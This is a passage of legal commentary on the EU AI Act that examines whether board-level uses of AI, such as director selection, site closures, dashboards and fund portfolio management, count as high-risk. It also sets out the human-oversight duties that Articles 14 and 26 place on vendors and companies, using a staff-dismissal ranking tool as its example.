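The AI Act treats choosing a director differently from choosing a merger target, because a system that compares potential directors evaluates people. Company lawyers would normally put the two choices in the same category. *AI and Strategic Decisions* (Mozzarelli and Schneider, 2026) treats both as strategic decisions, which have no precise procedure set in advance and leave the board wide discretion.

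Section 3.4 of the draft guidelines, which covers employment, does not settle whether choosing a non-executive director is "recruitment or selection". It does not mention company directors, and none of its examples concerns a seat on a board.

Executive directors may count as workers. The European Commission explains the term using case law, under which a worker performs services for pay, for a certain period and under another's direction. In *Balkaya* (2015), one of the judgments the Commission cites, the Court of Justice counted the managing director of a German limited company as a worker under EU law on collective redundancies. The director received a salary, held no shares and answered to the shareholders. Non-executive directors are less likely to meet this test because they supervise management independently and nobody directs their work day to day.

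However, point 4(a) does not require an employment relationship. It falls under an area that includes "access to self-employment", and the Commission extends "selection" to self-employed people whom a company is about to engage. The Commission also mentions people who are self-employed by choice or because of regulation but are "formally integrated" into the organisation they serve, which describes a paid non-executive director fairly well. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, reads the draft as covering workers, freelancers and independent contractors whatever their contractual status.

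One reason to doubt this conclusion is that shareholders usually elect directors to an office, which is not the same as hiring a contractor. Another is that the legislators listed employment uses because they can affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers (*Recital 57*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A retired banker with four board seats has less at stake than a courier whose income depends on a platform. But candidates for chief executive are not usually vulnerable either, and point 4(a) does not exclude them. On balance, a system for ranking candidates for a paid non-executive seat is probably high-risk. The argument is weaker for an unpaid seat, such as one on a charity's board.

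The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, not by each use, which limits how often this question arises. If a vendor sells a tool for evaluating job candidates in general, the tool is high-risk even when a nomination committee uses it to find a non-executive director. The uncertainty matters mainly for software that a vendor or the company itself designs only for board appointments. The Commission could settle the point in the final guidelines. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, according to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026).

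Some companies use software to analyse the board as a whole. A system that only reports that no current director has cybersecurity experience does not evaluate any candidate. If it then works out what qualifications the next director must have, it begins to resemble tools for writing job descriptions, which the Commission would not exempt, because those qualifications determine who can apply.

### Closing a site

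Suppose a company has twelve warehouses and wants to close two. An AI system ranks them by rent, transport costs and expected demand, the board closes the two ranked lowest, and 140 people lose their jobs. The system processed no information about those people. Section 3.4 of the draft does not address this situation either.

The system is arguably high-risk. Point 4(b) covers systems for making decisions that affect the termination of working relationships, and this part does not require the system to evaluate individuals, whereas the parts on allocating tasks and on monitoring refer to individual behaviour or the behaviour of persons. The European Commission also defines a decision broadly, as any act or omission attributable to the employer that materially affects a worker's contractual position, as closing a warehouse often does.

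The system is probably not high-risk. Its purpose is to compare sites, and any dismissals depend on a further decision, since the company could move the staff elsewhere. Recital 57 refers to discrimination and to threats to privacy and data protection, which are mainly risks of systems that assess people. The broad reading would also make the merger valuation tool high-risk whenever the board expected to cut jobs after the deal, and would do the same for most cost-cutting software. That does not fit the Commission's description of Annex III as a limited set of uses. A similar argument applies to a model that recommends a company-wide pay freeze, but the case for including that model is stronger because a pay freeze directly affects a term of everyone's contract.

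If an authority adopted the broad reading, the exemption for limited tasks would not cover the warehouse system. A ranking is a value judgement, and a recommendation to close two particular sites is too specific to count as preparatory.

The company should also check what data the system uses. If it ranks the warehouses partly by employees' performance ratings or absences, it is evaluating those employees, even if it reports only an average for each site. A system that predicts strikes from employees' involvement in trade unions could also be evaluating them, since the Commission counts that involvement as behaviour under point 4(b). If the system also lists which employees should leave, it has the same purpose as the dismissal-ranking tool.

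### Summaries for the board

Boards of large companies seldom use personnel software. Management runs it, and the board receives a summary. If management uses a high-risk system to score 8,000 employees, and the board's dashboard shows how many are in each performance band, is the dashboard high-risk too?

A dashboard is often not an AI system, because software that only counts and charts data falls outside the Act's definition. If the dashboard does use AI, for example to write a commentary on the figures, the next question is whether it influences decisions about individuals. The European Commission treats linked systems as one system if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. A chart of performance bands might lead the board to spend more on training, but it does not affect what happens to any particular employee.

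The draft's treatment of banks supports this answer. Some banks feed the results of their credit-scoring system into a separate model that calculates how much capital they must hold. The Commission considers the scoring system high-risk but not the capital model. So a system does not become high-risk merely because it uses the output of a high-risk one. The Commission adds that whether the two are really separate systems depends on the facts of each case.

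The answer changes if the dashboard names the 60 lowest-scoring employees and the board decides whom to dismiss from that list. The dashboard then gives the board the scores it acts on, and together with the scoring software it influences decisions about individual employees. *The EU AI Act's Silent Impact on Corporate Roles* (Passador, 2025) includes dashboards that influence promotion or dismissal among the high-risk systems that companies use.

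The draft gives the example of a manufacturer's AI system that collects attendance records from a timekeeping application and sends them to managers as reports and dashboards. The Commission exempts this system as preparatory. It only consolidates what employees have entered themselves and does not score or flag anyone. A dashboard that passes on AI-generated performance scores contains evaluations, so a company cannot rely on this example to exempt it.

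A board that wants to know whether the company hires fairly could use an AI system that looks for bias in past hiring decisions. The Commission would exempt such a system if it uses anonymised data and is not used in current recruitment.

The scoring system behind the board's dashboard remains high-risk whether or not the dashboard itself is, so the company still has to ensure that someone oversees the scoring system.

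### Does delegation trigger the duty?

The Act can require human oversight of an AI tool that barely affects what the board does, yet require none when a company hands a decision over to AI entirely.

Suppose a board tells an AI system to find a competitor worth up to €400 million, negotiate the price and submit a binding bid, and the directors do not look at the target before the system acts. Annex III does not list this purpose, so Article 14 does not apply and the company does not have to appoint an overseer. Now suppose another board asks for AI scores of 200 employees, disagrees with most of them and decides on promotions largely for its own reasons. That system is high-risk, so from December 2027 the company will have to assign someone to oversee it, unless the transitional exemption for older systems applies.

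Whether a system is high-risk again depends on its purpose. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* warns employers that adding a human reviewer does not take a tool out of the high-risk class. By the same reasoning, if a decision is not on the high-risk list, removing people from it does not make the system high-risk.

Some of the draft's language seems to make reliance matter. Under paragraph 258, a system is used "to make decisions" about employees if it decides automatically or if a person formally decides but relies significantly on its output. Angene goes further and describes material influence on employment decisions as the key issue. A company might infer that a tool is not high-risk if the board gives its scores little weight.

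A tool that systematically scores employees' performance falls under point 4(b) of Annex III even if nobody has yet decided anything on the basis of the scores. The provider determines the tool's intended purpose before the board sees any scores, and a board's doubts about them do not change that purpose. The Commission also treats monitoring or evaluating workers as a separate high-risk use, whether or not it affects a formal term of their contracts. Whether the scores materially influence decisions matters more for the exemption in Article 6(3), but a tool that scores individual employees will usually fail to qualify because it profiles them.

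Delegation matters more under data protection law. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. As Mozzarelli and Schneider note, the Court of Justice has interpreted this right as a prohibition, although the GDPR allows some exceptions. A company that lets software dismiss people without human involvement could therefore breach the GDPR. Article 22 protects only individuals, so it does not stop a board from letting software decide whether to bid for another company.

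A broad delegation can also lead to a listed use by accident. If a board instructs an AI agent to restructure a loss-making division within a fixed budget, the agent may move from comparing product lines to scoring staff. The company might then have given a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose and become its provider. The board can reduce this risk by instructing the agent not to evaluate employees and by enforcing that limit technically.

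### The criticism that Annex III leaves out business decisions

Mozzarelli and Schneider argue that the Act is inadequate for strategic decisions. They note that Annex III omits many business uses of AI, and that none of the EU's digital rules addresses the particular risks of directors using AI in strategic decisions. In their view, the legislators treated AI as a product that someone must keep safe, and paid too little attention to how people and software make decisions together.

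Passador, by contrast, writes that the high-risk class "cuts directly into the marrow of ordinary business functions" such as hiring, credit and insurance. Both descriptions are accurate, because the Act heavily affects personnel departments and retail banking but hardly touches the decisions that boards usually regard as their own.

The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, not shareholders' money. The European Commission describes the high-risk class as limited and proportionate. Shareholders who lose money on an AI-led acquisition can vote against the directors, sell their shares or, in some cases, rely on the directors' duties under company law. A rejected job applicant has none of these options and often cannot find out how the system reached its result.

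This reply is convincing for shareholders but less so for employees. A badly judged merger or site closure can put hundreds of people out of work, and they have no more control over the board's software than a rejected applicant has over the employer's. The Act protects them from an unfair ranking in the redundancy round that follows, but not from a faulty forecast that made the redundancies seem necessary. Yusifli argues that even where the Act applies at work, its product-safety approach does not adequately address employers' power over workers, and calls for additional rules specific to employment.

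Adding mergers and strategy to Annex III would probably not solve the problem, and Mozzarelli and Schneider's analysis suggests why. They think the Act's model of oversight can work for routine decisions, where a person can check whether the software followed a procedure that people set in advance. A merger has no such procedure or single correct answer. An overseer could press the stop button, but would have little besides their own view of the deal against which to check the system's recommendation. Mozzarelli and Schneider would prefer rules that keep people in command of strategic decisions and shape from the beginning how they work with the software. Their proposal is stronger than extending Annex III, but it would require new legislation.

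## Investment funds and their managers

The AI Act treats a fund manager that lets AI choose its investments much like a board that lets AI value a takeover target. Annex III lists neither use, so the Act does not require anyone to oversee the system. But fund managers are licensed, and financial law governs how they invest, which tasks they may delegate to other firms and what the people in charge must know. For most AI in funds, any duty of oversight comes from those rules.

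### Who makes the decisions in a fund

EU law has two main categories of fund. UCITS (undertakings for collective investment in transferable securities) hold mostly shares, bonds and other liquid assets, and the UCITS Directive lets managers sell them to the public throughout the EU. Other funds, such as hedge funds, private equity and property funds, are alternative investment funds (AIFs). The Alternative Investment Fund Managers Directive (AIFMD) regulates the firms that manage them.

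An Irish equity fund organised as a company might, for example, have a board that appoints and supervises a licensed manager. The manager is responsible for investing the fund's money and controlling its risks, but it might delegate the choice of shares to an asset manager in New York, which it then monitors. Other structures are simpler. A self-managed fund has no external manager, and a fund that exists only as a contract has no board of its own.

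If the New York firm uses AI to choose the shares, it is normally the deployer. The Act can apply to a deployer outside the EU if the AI's output is used in the Union. BAHR's *The EU AI Act*, a Norwegian law firm's guide for asset managers, gives an investment decision for an EU alternative investment fund (AIF) as an example of such output.

Using AI does not change who is legally responsible for the investments. The Maltese law firm Mamo TCV concludes that licensed managers keep their investment discretion and any liability for misapplying it. The delegation rules in both directives support this, because they allow a manager to delegate portfolio management only to another firm, which must normally have a licence for asset management. Software is not a firm, so a manager who follows its recommendations has made the decision. However, if an outside vendor runs the model and the manager executes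 every order the vendor sends, a supervisor could conclude that the vendor is managing the portfolio without a licence.

### Is portfolio management high-risk?

Mamo TCV states that Annex III does not list AI systems for portfolio management. But the American law firm Venable writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Investment Management* (December 2025) that the Act classifies uses "such as credit scoring and portfolio decisioning" as high-risk.

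The Act supports Mamo TCV. The only financial uses listed in Annex III are credit and insurance, in point 5, and no entry mentions portfolios, securities or trading. Venable is right about credit scoring, at least for individuals, but cites no provision that covers portfolio decisions.

Venable's article is also unreliable on what the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national supervisors of securities markets, has said about AI. It quotes ESMA as saying that firms "must take full responsibility" for what their AI systems do, but its source is a Reuters news report, *EU watchdog says banks must take full responsibility when using AI* (2024), and ESMA's own statement does not contain those words. The statement does make governing bodies responsible for decisions taken with AI, but it does not classify any use as high-risk.

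The European Commission's draft guidelines also fit Mamo TCV's reading. Paragraph 304 excludes the acquisition of stocks and securities, and access to complex financial instruments, from the "essential private services" relevant to point 5(b). The draft also excludes systems that classify customers to assess whether a product suits them, as long as the classification is not used in a credit assessment. This matters for robo-advisers, which recommend investments to individuals based on their finances and risk tolerance. Robo-advisers usually profile their clients, but profiling alone does not make a system high-risk.

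ESMA appears to agree. Its survey presentation, *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), counted systems for portfolio optimisation, algorithmic trading and robo-advice but reported "no apparent high-risk use cases" under the Act.

If the final guidelines keep the Commission's broad approach to the intended purpose of general-purpose assistants, an assistant that analysts use only for share research could be classed as high-risk because its maker also promotes it for recruitment.

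### Uses that are high-risk

BAHR identifies three listed uses that are realistically relevant to asset managers: credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, and the management of staff.

Most private credit funds lend to companies, so the models they use to assess borrowers are not high-risk. If a fund lends to consumers, where national law permits this, and uses AI to score applicants, that system is high-risk.

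AI used to buy existing loans is harder to classify. Suppose a fund bidding for 20,000 car loans uses AI to predict how many borrowers will default. If the model scores each borrower, it evaluates the creditworthiness of individuals, and point 5(b) literally applies. But nobody gains or loses access to credit because of the score. The Commission's draft also excludes systems that only monitor a lender's exposure for internal prudential purposes after it has granted the credit, and systems that only evaluate collateral. It does not discuss loan purchases, but by analogy the fund has a good argument that its model is not high-risk. The fund would lose that argument if it later used the scores to decide whose credit to extend.

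Mamo TCV also advises managers with insurance-linked strategies to check their position under the Act. Many of these strategies don't involve assessing individuals. A fund that invests in catastrophe bonds, for example, estimates the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. A fund that buys life insurance policies from their holders is more likely to have a high-risk system, because it may use AI to predict how long each insured person will live. Paragraph 312 of the draft describes risk assessment as evaluating someone's risk profile to decide whether to offer, deny, revoke or deliver insurance services. The fund makes none of those decisions, so its system is probably not high-risk, although its prediction affects how much the policyholder receives for the policy.

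The rules on staff management can affect any fund manager with employees. An AI system that attributes a fund's returns to individual portfolio managers and proposes their bonuses is high-risk under point 4(b), even though the system that picked the shares is not. A system that compares outside firms to find a delegate is probably not high-risk, unless it in effect evaluates particular people at those firms.

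### What financial law requires

Four sets of EU rules are particularly important when a manager relies on AI. Two come from MiFID II (the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive), and one is DORA (the Digital Operational Resilience Act).

| Rules | When they matter | What they expect of the people in charge |
|---|---|---|
| UCITS Directive and AIFMD | A manager invests for a fund | Senior managers oversee the approval of investment strategies and check regularly that the firm follows them and respects its risk limits |
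| MiFID II, general rules | A firm advises individual clients or manages their portfolios | The management body defines and oversees the firm's governance arrangements and is accountable for them |
| MiFID II, algorithmic trading | Software sets the terms of orders with little or no human intervention | Senior managers designate someone to authorise new algorithms, and approve an annual validation report |
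| DORA | A firm's technology, including AI, creates operational risks | The management body approves and oversees the framework for managing these risks and is responsible for it |

The detailed rules under the UCITS Directive and AIFMD were not written for AI, but they apply when a manager uses it. They require the manager to select and monitor investments diligently and to understand the assets it buys. A manager that buys whatever a model proposes, without knowing what the assets are, would breach that requirement. The rules do not specify how well the manager must understand the model itself. The manager of a fund holding 2,000 shares could comply through tested selection criteria, risk limits and regular checks, without a person studying every purchase.

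A licensed manager that delegates remains liable to the fund and its investors. It must be able to monitor its delegate effectively at any time, give further instructions and withdraw the mandate immediately if investors' interests require it. It may not delegate so much that it becomes a "letter-box entity", a manager in name only. The Irish fund's manager therefore needs to know whether the New York firm's AI only suggests shares or in practice chooses them, and the delegation contract should entitle it to that information. The manager's powers over its delegate partly resemble human oversight under Article 14, but they apply to another firm, which may be the only one able to stop the system.

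The rules on algorithmic trading are the closest equivalent to Article 14 in financial law. A firm must test its algorithms, set trading limits, monitor orders in real time and have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. These controls apply to investment firms and to fund managers that trade directly as members of an exchange. They may not apply to a manager that sends its orders through a broker, and they do not apply to AI that recommends a share to a person who then decides on the order. No EU rule requires a kill switch for an AI system that bids for companies, so the €400 million acquisition has no equivalent safeguard.

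Investors who lose money may find it hard to prove that AI caused the loss. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive whose presumptions of causation would have helped claimants, but withdrew it in 2025. Mamo TCV notes that claims now depend mainly on national contract and tort law, breaches of financial regulation, and product liability.

### ESMA's 2024 statement

ESMA's most direct guidance on governing bodies is *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a statement of 30 May 2024 on how MiFID II applies to firms that use AI in retail investment services. Under the statement, the management body is responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The management body should have an "appropriate understanding" of how the firm uses AI, ensure appropriate oversight and set up governance structures that monitor the tools' performance and effects.

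ESMA also expects firms to test AI systems in proportion to their scale, complexity and risks, and to run periodic stress tests under extreme market conditions. Firms should keep records of how they use AI, including the decision-making processes, data sources, algorithms and any later changes. When they buy AI from a vendor, the MiFID II rules on outsourcing important functions may apply. ESMA also expects controls on employees who use tools such as ChatGPT without senior management's knowledge, so a governing body must also pay attention to systems it hasn't approved.

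The statement concerns services to retail clients, a narrower scope than some summaries suggest. A fund is a professional client of the firm that manages its portfolio, so strictly speaking the statement does not cover the New York firm's work for the Irish fund, even if many of the fund's investors are private individuals. Mamo TCV nevertheless describes ESMA's guidance under MiFID II, AIFMD and the UCITS Directive as the principal EU financial guidance on AI in funds. Fund managers would do well to follow the statement, because it is hard to see how a manager could meet its own duties of diligence and risk management with less testing or weaker records.

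### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article on the funds sector by the law firm A&L Goodbody, summarises the Central Bank of Ireland's supervisory report of February 2025. The central bank stresses human oversight and warns that relying on AI to select shares, or to apply the UCITS diversification rules, could lead to bias and poor investment decisions. It also expects firms to be clear about who is accountable for deciding to use AI in a given process, and not to adopt AI merely because it can do the job. A&L Goodbody advises senior managers to audit how far a fund's strategy depends on AI and to check that the fund's marketing does not exaggerate that dependence.

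The Dutch supervisor, the AFM, shares this concern about marketing. In *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026), it expects managers to tell clients how large a role AI plays in investment policy or in choosing a portfolio.

Other recent guidance focuses on technology risk. In December 2025, BaFin, the German financial supervisor, published non-binding guidance on the IT risks of using AI in financial companies, the National Law Review reports. In July 2026, ESMA and the EU's banking and insurance authorities, EBA and EIOPA, issued a joint statement on the cyber risks of the most advanced AI models. They expect financial firms to have robust governance and risk management for those risks, according to A&L Goodbody's *Asset Management & Investment Funds* (2026). The statement could help a board protect its systems from attack, but it would not help the board decide whether to trust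 an AI system's view of a share.

EIOPA has gone further for insurers with an August 2025 opinion that covers AI systems that are neither banned nor high-risk under the Act and includes human oversight among its principles. The EBA compared the Act with EU banking and payments law and reported in November 2025 that it had found no significant contradictions.

ESMA considers the existing financial rules fit for purpose, with more detail where necessary, and cites its February 2026 supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading as an example. In a review published in May, ESMA (2026) found that most fund managers comply with the key requirements on compliance and internal audit, but also identified governance weaknesses, including at board level. National supervisors have since begun to examine risk management at fund managers, including how it is reported to governing bodies. Regulation Tomorrow's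 *ESMA launches CSA with NCAs on the risk management function* (2026) gives 2028 as the date for the final report. Neither review is specifically about AI, but a board that supervises its risk managers poorly will probably also supervise their AI systems poorly.

### Special provisions for financial institutions

The AI Act lets a financial firm that uses a high-risk system meet some of its duties through governance rules it must already follow. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor how a high-risk system operates, and a financial institution meets this duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. Under Article 26(6), deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs, generally for at least six months, and a financial institution keeps them with the records that financial services law requires. Article 17(4) similarly lets financial institutions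 that are providers meet most of the Act's quality management requirements through those governance rules, but not the requirements on risk management, post-market monitoring or reporting serious incidents.

Even with these concessions, Article 26(2) still requires a bank or fund manager to assign competent people to oversee the system. The concession on monitoring also does not clearly cover the other duties in Article 26(5), such as reporting serious incidents.

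The Act's recitals explain the concessions mainly in terms of banks and insurers. Article 26 itself refers to financial institutions subject to governance requirements under EU financial services law, which should include UCITS and AIF managers. It also does not limit the concession to financial uses of AI. On a literal reading, a fund manager could meet its duty to monitor an AI tool that ranks employees for dismissal by complying with AIFMD's governance rules. But those rules protect investors and financial stability, and complying with them may reveal nothing about whether the tool treats employees fairly. A manager would be safer monitoring the tool separately.

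Article 74(6) normally makes the national financial supervisor responsible for enforcing the high-risk rules against financial institutions, but only where the AI system is directly connected with their financial services. K&L Gates' *Investment Management Client Alert August 2026* (2026) explains that a German law in force since 29 July 2026 gives BaFin this role for banks, securities firms and asset management companies, among others. The Federal Network Agency oversees AI for personnel management instead. A German fund manager will therefore answer to BaFin for a consumer-credit model and to the Federal Network Agency for a staff-ranking tool.

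AI that selects shares is directly connected with a regulated activity, so BaFin would also enforce the Act's bans and transparency duties if they applied to that AI. But BaFin would normally use fund law to examine how well a manager oversees the AI. In Ireland, the Central Bank has a comparable role under the Act, according to William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*.

### How far funds rely on AI

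The most detailed evidence on EU funds comes from ESMA's *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025). ESMA's researchers searched 825,000 regulatory and marketing documents from 44,000 funds for the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in 22 languages. They then read the matching passages to separate funds that use AI to invest from funds that invest in AI companies.

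The study found 145 funds that said they used AI, and 133 of them were open to retail investors. The number on the market at any one time peaked at 115 in mid-2023 and fell to 106 by early 2024. These funds managed just over €13 billion, about 0.1% of the assets of all UCITS. AI appeared to be the main driver of investment decisions in only about 30% of the 145, and those funds held 5% of the group's assets.

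The researchers had to use some judgement to decide whether AI was the main driver of a fund's strategy. They included a fund that relied primarily on its own AI model to score shares, but not one that used machine learning "to help identify" promising shares. A fund's name was not a reliable guide. About a third of the funds had AI or machine learning in their names, but AI primarily determined the strategy in only about half of those.

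The study relied on what funds disclosed, so it almost certainly missed many that use AI for research. It is a better guide to funds that AI largely runs, since a fund would normally describe such a strategy to investors. But its coverage of AIFs was limited, so it provides little information about hedge funds, some of which trade systematically. ESMA also found no significant difference in returns between funds that said they used AI and other funds, which gives a governing body little basis for citing performance to justify heavier reliance on AI.

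In a newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, ESMA asked firms directly about their use of AI. It received 728 responses, including 277 from investment managers, and firms reported 836 uses of AI, either in operation or in development. Most were support tasks such as drafting, summarising and processing data. Only about 6% involved portfolio risk management (20 uses), portfolio optimisation (19), algorithmic or high-frequency trading (13) or robo-advice (2).

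Firms described 5% of all their AI uses as highly autonomous, with a "human out of the loop". ESMA's presentation does not show how many of these uses involved investment decisions, so the figure does not measure the share of portfolios that AI runs alone. The sample is also uneven, with 319 responses from Portugal and Malta combined and five from Luxembourg, the EU's largest fund centre.

National figures suggest that use is spreading. The AFM surveyed 323 Dutch institutions and found that 53% used AI or planned to within a year, with the share as high as 75% among large asset managers and proprietary traders. They mainly used it to analyse data and process information. In France, the AMF's *The use of AI by financial market participants in France* (2026) also reports steady growth over several years. On this evidence, most managers use AI to inform the people who make investment decisions,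 and few let AI make the decisions itself. However, ESMA's survey is more than a year old, and 17% of the uses it recorded involved AI agents, some of which can place trades themselves.

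## What the oversight duty requires in practice

Suppose the company that has to cut 60 jobs has 600 employees and buys its ranking tool from a vendor. The tool scores everyone, and the personnel department sends the board the 60 names with the lowest scores. The directors have a two-hour meeting to approve the dismissals. Even if they discuss nothing else, they have two minutes for each name, or 12 seconds for each employee if they check all 600 scores.

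In this example, the vendor first sold the high-risk tool in 2028, so the transitional exemption for older systems does not apply. The company uses the tool as sold, so the vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer. The company has not assigned anyone to oversee the tool, because management thinks a board vote is enough oversight.

### Article 14: what the vendor has to build

Article 14 is mainly about design. Its first paragraph requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The AI Omnibus did not amend this article. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, marks no amendments.

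The Act does not define "effectively", but the article's second paragraph gives the aim of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It refers in particular to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. In the example, the most obvious risk is discrimination, since the tool might score people lower after parental leave or a long illness. An overseer who checked only that the 60 dismissals would save enough money would not be serving the aim of oversight.

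The vendor also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. If its instructions tell customers to review each case, approving the whole list at once is misuse, and the vendor can easily foresee that a busy board will do it. The vendor should design against this, for instance by leaving out any button that approves all cases at once.

The third paragraph requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. Here, the risk should probably count for more than the tool's low autonomy. The tool only produces scores, which might justify lighter measures, but a wrong score can lead to someone losing their job, and low autonomy is little protection if the people who receive the scores adopt them unchanged.

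The third paragraph also divides oversight measures into two types, and the provider may use either or both. The provider builds some measures into the system, when technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. For example, the vendor might build a screen that explains each score, and instruct customers to have a trained person review every proposed dismissal. The vendor must decide on these measures before the tool goes on the market, and cannot leave customers to devise them.

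Oversight may be technically difficult if the vendor built its tool on another company's language model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist for providers of hiring software. According to the paper, software that counts matching keywords is comparatively easy to audit. Newer systems convert CVs and job descriptions into long lists of numbers and measure how similar they are, or have a language model score the match directly. The vendor may then be unable to get enough technical information from the model's maker to demonstrate compliance, and the deployer may struggle to oversee the system meaningfully.

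Their checklist has not yet been tested empirically, and it concerns hiring, but a tool that reads appraisals could have the same problem. The words "when technically feasible" qualify only the built-in measures, not the requirement in the first paragraph, so they do not solve the problem for the vendor. If neither the tool's features nor the customer's own checks could make oversight effective, the vendor should not sell the tool for this purpose.

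### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The Act leaves most of the methods open, and the right-hand column of the table gives possible ones for the example.

| The overseer must be able to | In the dismissal round, this could mean |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it | Accuracy figures for similar workforces, a list of known weaknesses (such as employees with few appraisals) and alerts about odd results |
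| (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Training, and a screen that asks for the reviewer's own view before showing the score |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what the score measures, what lowered it and how precise it is |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to take someone off the list that also corrects the personnel records |
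| (e) Intervene or stop the system | A control that blocks the whole list before any dismissal notices go out |

The vendor has to enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". This gives makers of minor tools some flexibility, but software for choosing whom to dismiss probably has to support all five.

The directors in the example have almost none of the information they would need for abilities (a) and (c). Suppose the last person on the list has a score of 41.2, and the next person, who keeps their job, has 41.3. If the tool's scores are typically off by five points, that difference is meaningless, and there may be dozens of people whom the tool cannot reliably tell apart. The directors cannot see this from a list of 60 names. An overseer needs to see the scores on both sides of the cut-off, with their margins of error.

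The Act emphasizes automation bias in systems that, like this tool, provide information or recommendations for people's decisions. But the vendor only has to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. Awareness may not prevent it, so a careful vendor would also consider what overseers see first.

Ability (d) must exist "in any particular situation", so overseers need to be able to override a single employee's score as well as reject the tool altogether. The directors already have the formal power to strike out a name, but they have no basis for using it if they see only a name and a number. The Act does not require overseers to override a minimum share of results, so leaving a list unchanged after review is not in itself a breach, though an authority would probably want to know what the reviewers had looked at.

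Stopping this kind of tool also differs from stopping a machine, because the tool may finish its calculations in minutes, while the harm comes later, when people lose their jobs. If the personnel software automatically sends out notices after the board's vote, the stop button or an equivalent procedure has to halt the notices as well as the scoring.

The Act expressly requires a person to approve every output only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people in a crowd by their faces. Under Article 14(5), at least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The Act therefore doesn't require two reviewers for the 60 dismissals. It requires one person to review each case only if oversight would otherwise be ineffective or the vendor's instructions require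 it. Because the stakes are high and there are only 60 cases, oversight without individual review would probably be ineffective.

### Article 26: what the company has to do

Article 26 gives deployers their own duties. Data Protection Report explains that these concern the risks that arise from how an organisation uses a system in practice. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes a common misconception among deployers that compliance is the vendor's job. The Omnibus did not change the duties. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, which predates the Omnibus, matches the amended version in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

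The company must first take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the tool according to the vendor's instructions. These should include the oversight measures that the vendor has left to its customers, so following them can be demanding. If they require a trained person to review each case, a two-hour vote on the whole list breaches Article 26, even if every name on it is justified. Vendors have some incentive to write strict instructions, since these shift work and blame to the customer, so the company would do well to read them before it signs the contract. Article 26(3) leaves the company free to decide how to organise its staff and resources to follow the instructions.

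Under Article 26(2), the company must assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. In the example:

- Competence means understanding appraisals as well as the limits of a statistical score.
- Training should cover this particular tool.
- Authority has to include removing a name even when management still wants 60 dismissals.
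- Support includes access to personnel files, someone at the vendor who answers questions, and time.

The Act sets no minimum time per case. But two minutes per case without a personnel file can hardly count as the necessary support if the board's vote is the only human check. The same two-hour meeting may be adequate if trained overseers have already examined the cases.

Data protection law gives companies some idea of the standard. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews reports that Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher on AI regulation, believes the GDPR already requires "meaningful" human involvement in automated decisions and offers some guidance on organising oversight. Kutterer adds that training will be of limited help if people cannot understand how the system reaches its results.

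To the extent that the company controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. The vendor cannot do this for it. If one department stopped writing appraisals in 2026, or one manager grades far more harshly than the others, the scores will reflect that, and probably only the company will know.

Once the tool is in use, the company must monitor it according to the instructions. Financial institutions can meet this duty through their existing governance rules. Suppose an overseer notices that employees back from parental leave score about ten points lower than their colleagues because the tool treats missing months as low output. If the company has reason to consider that using the tool as instructed may endanger people's fundamental rights, it must suspend its use, even during a round of dismissals, and inform the vendor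 or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

A stricter reporting duty applies to serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. If the company had already dismissed people based on those scores, in breach of EU equality law, it would have to inform the vendor immediately, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Whoever monitors a personnel tool should know that the term covers such breaches, because many companies would think only of accidents or cyberattacks.

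The company must also keep the tool's automatic logs, as far as it controls them, for a period appropriate to the tool's purpose, usually at least six months. Six months may be too short for dismissals, because litigation often lasts longer, but data protection law limits how long the company can keep personal data. If the vendor hosts the tool, the vendor may control the logs. As the tool's provider, it then has a similar duty to keep them, but the company should secure access to them in the contract.

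Before the company uses the tool, Article 26(7) requires it to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to a high-risk system. The affected workers are all 600 people the tool will score, not just the 60 on the list. Article 26(11) also requires deployers to inform people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. One well-written notice could probably satisfy both provisions.

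These duties require notice but not consent. National law or collective agreements can give workers stronger rights, as Article 2(11) confirms. Separately, EU law on collective redundancies requires an employer to consult workers' representatives before dismissals on this scale.

### Impact assessments and explanations

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, how human oversight will work, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results.

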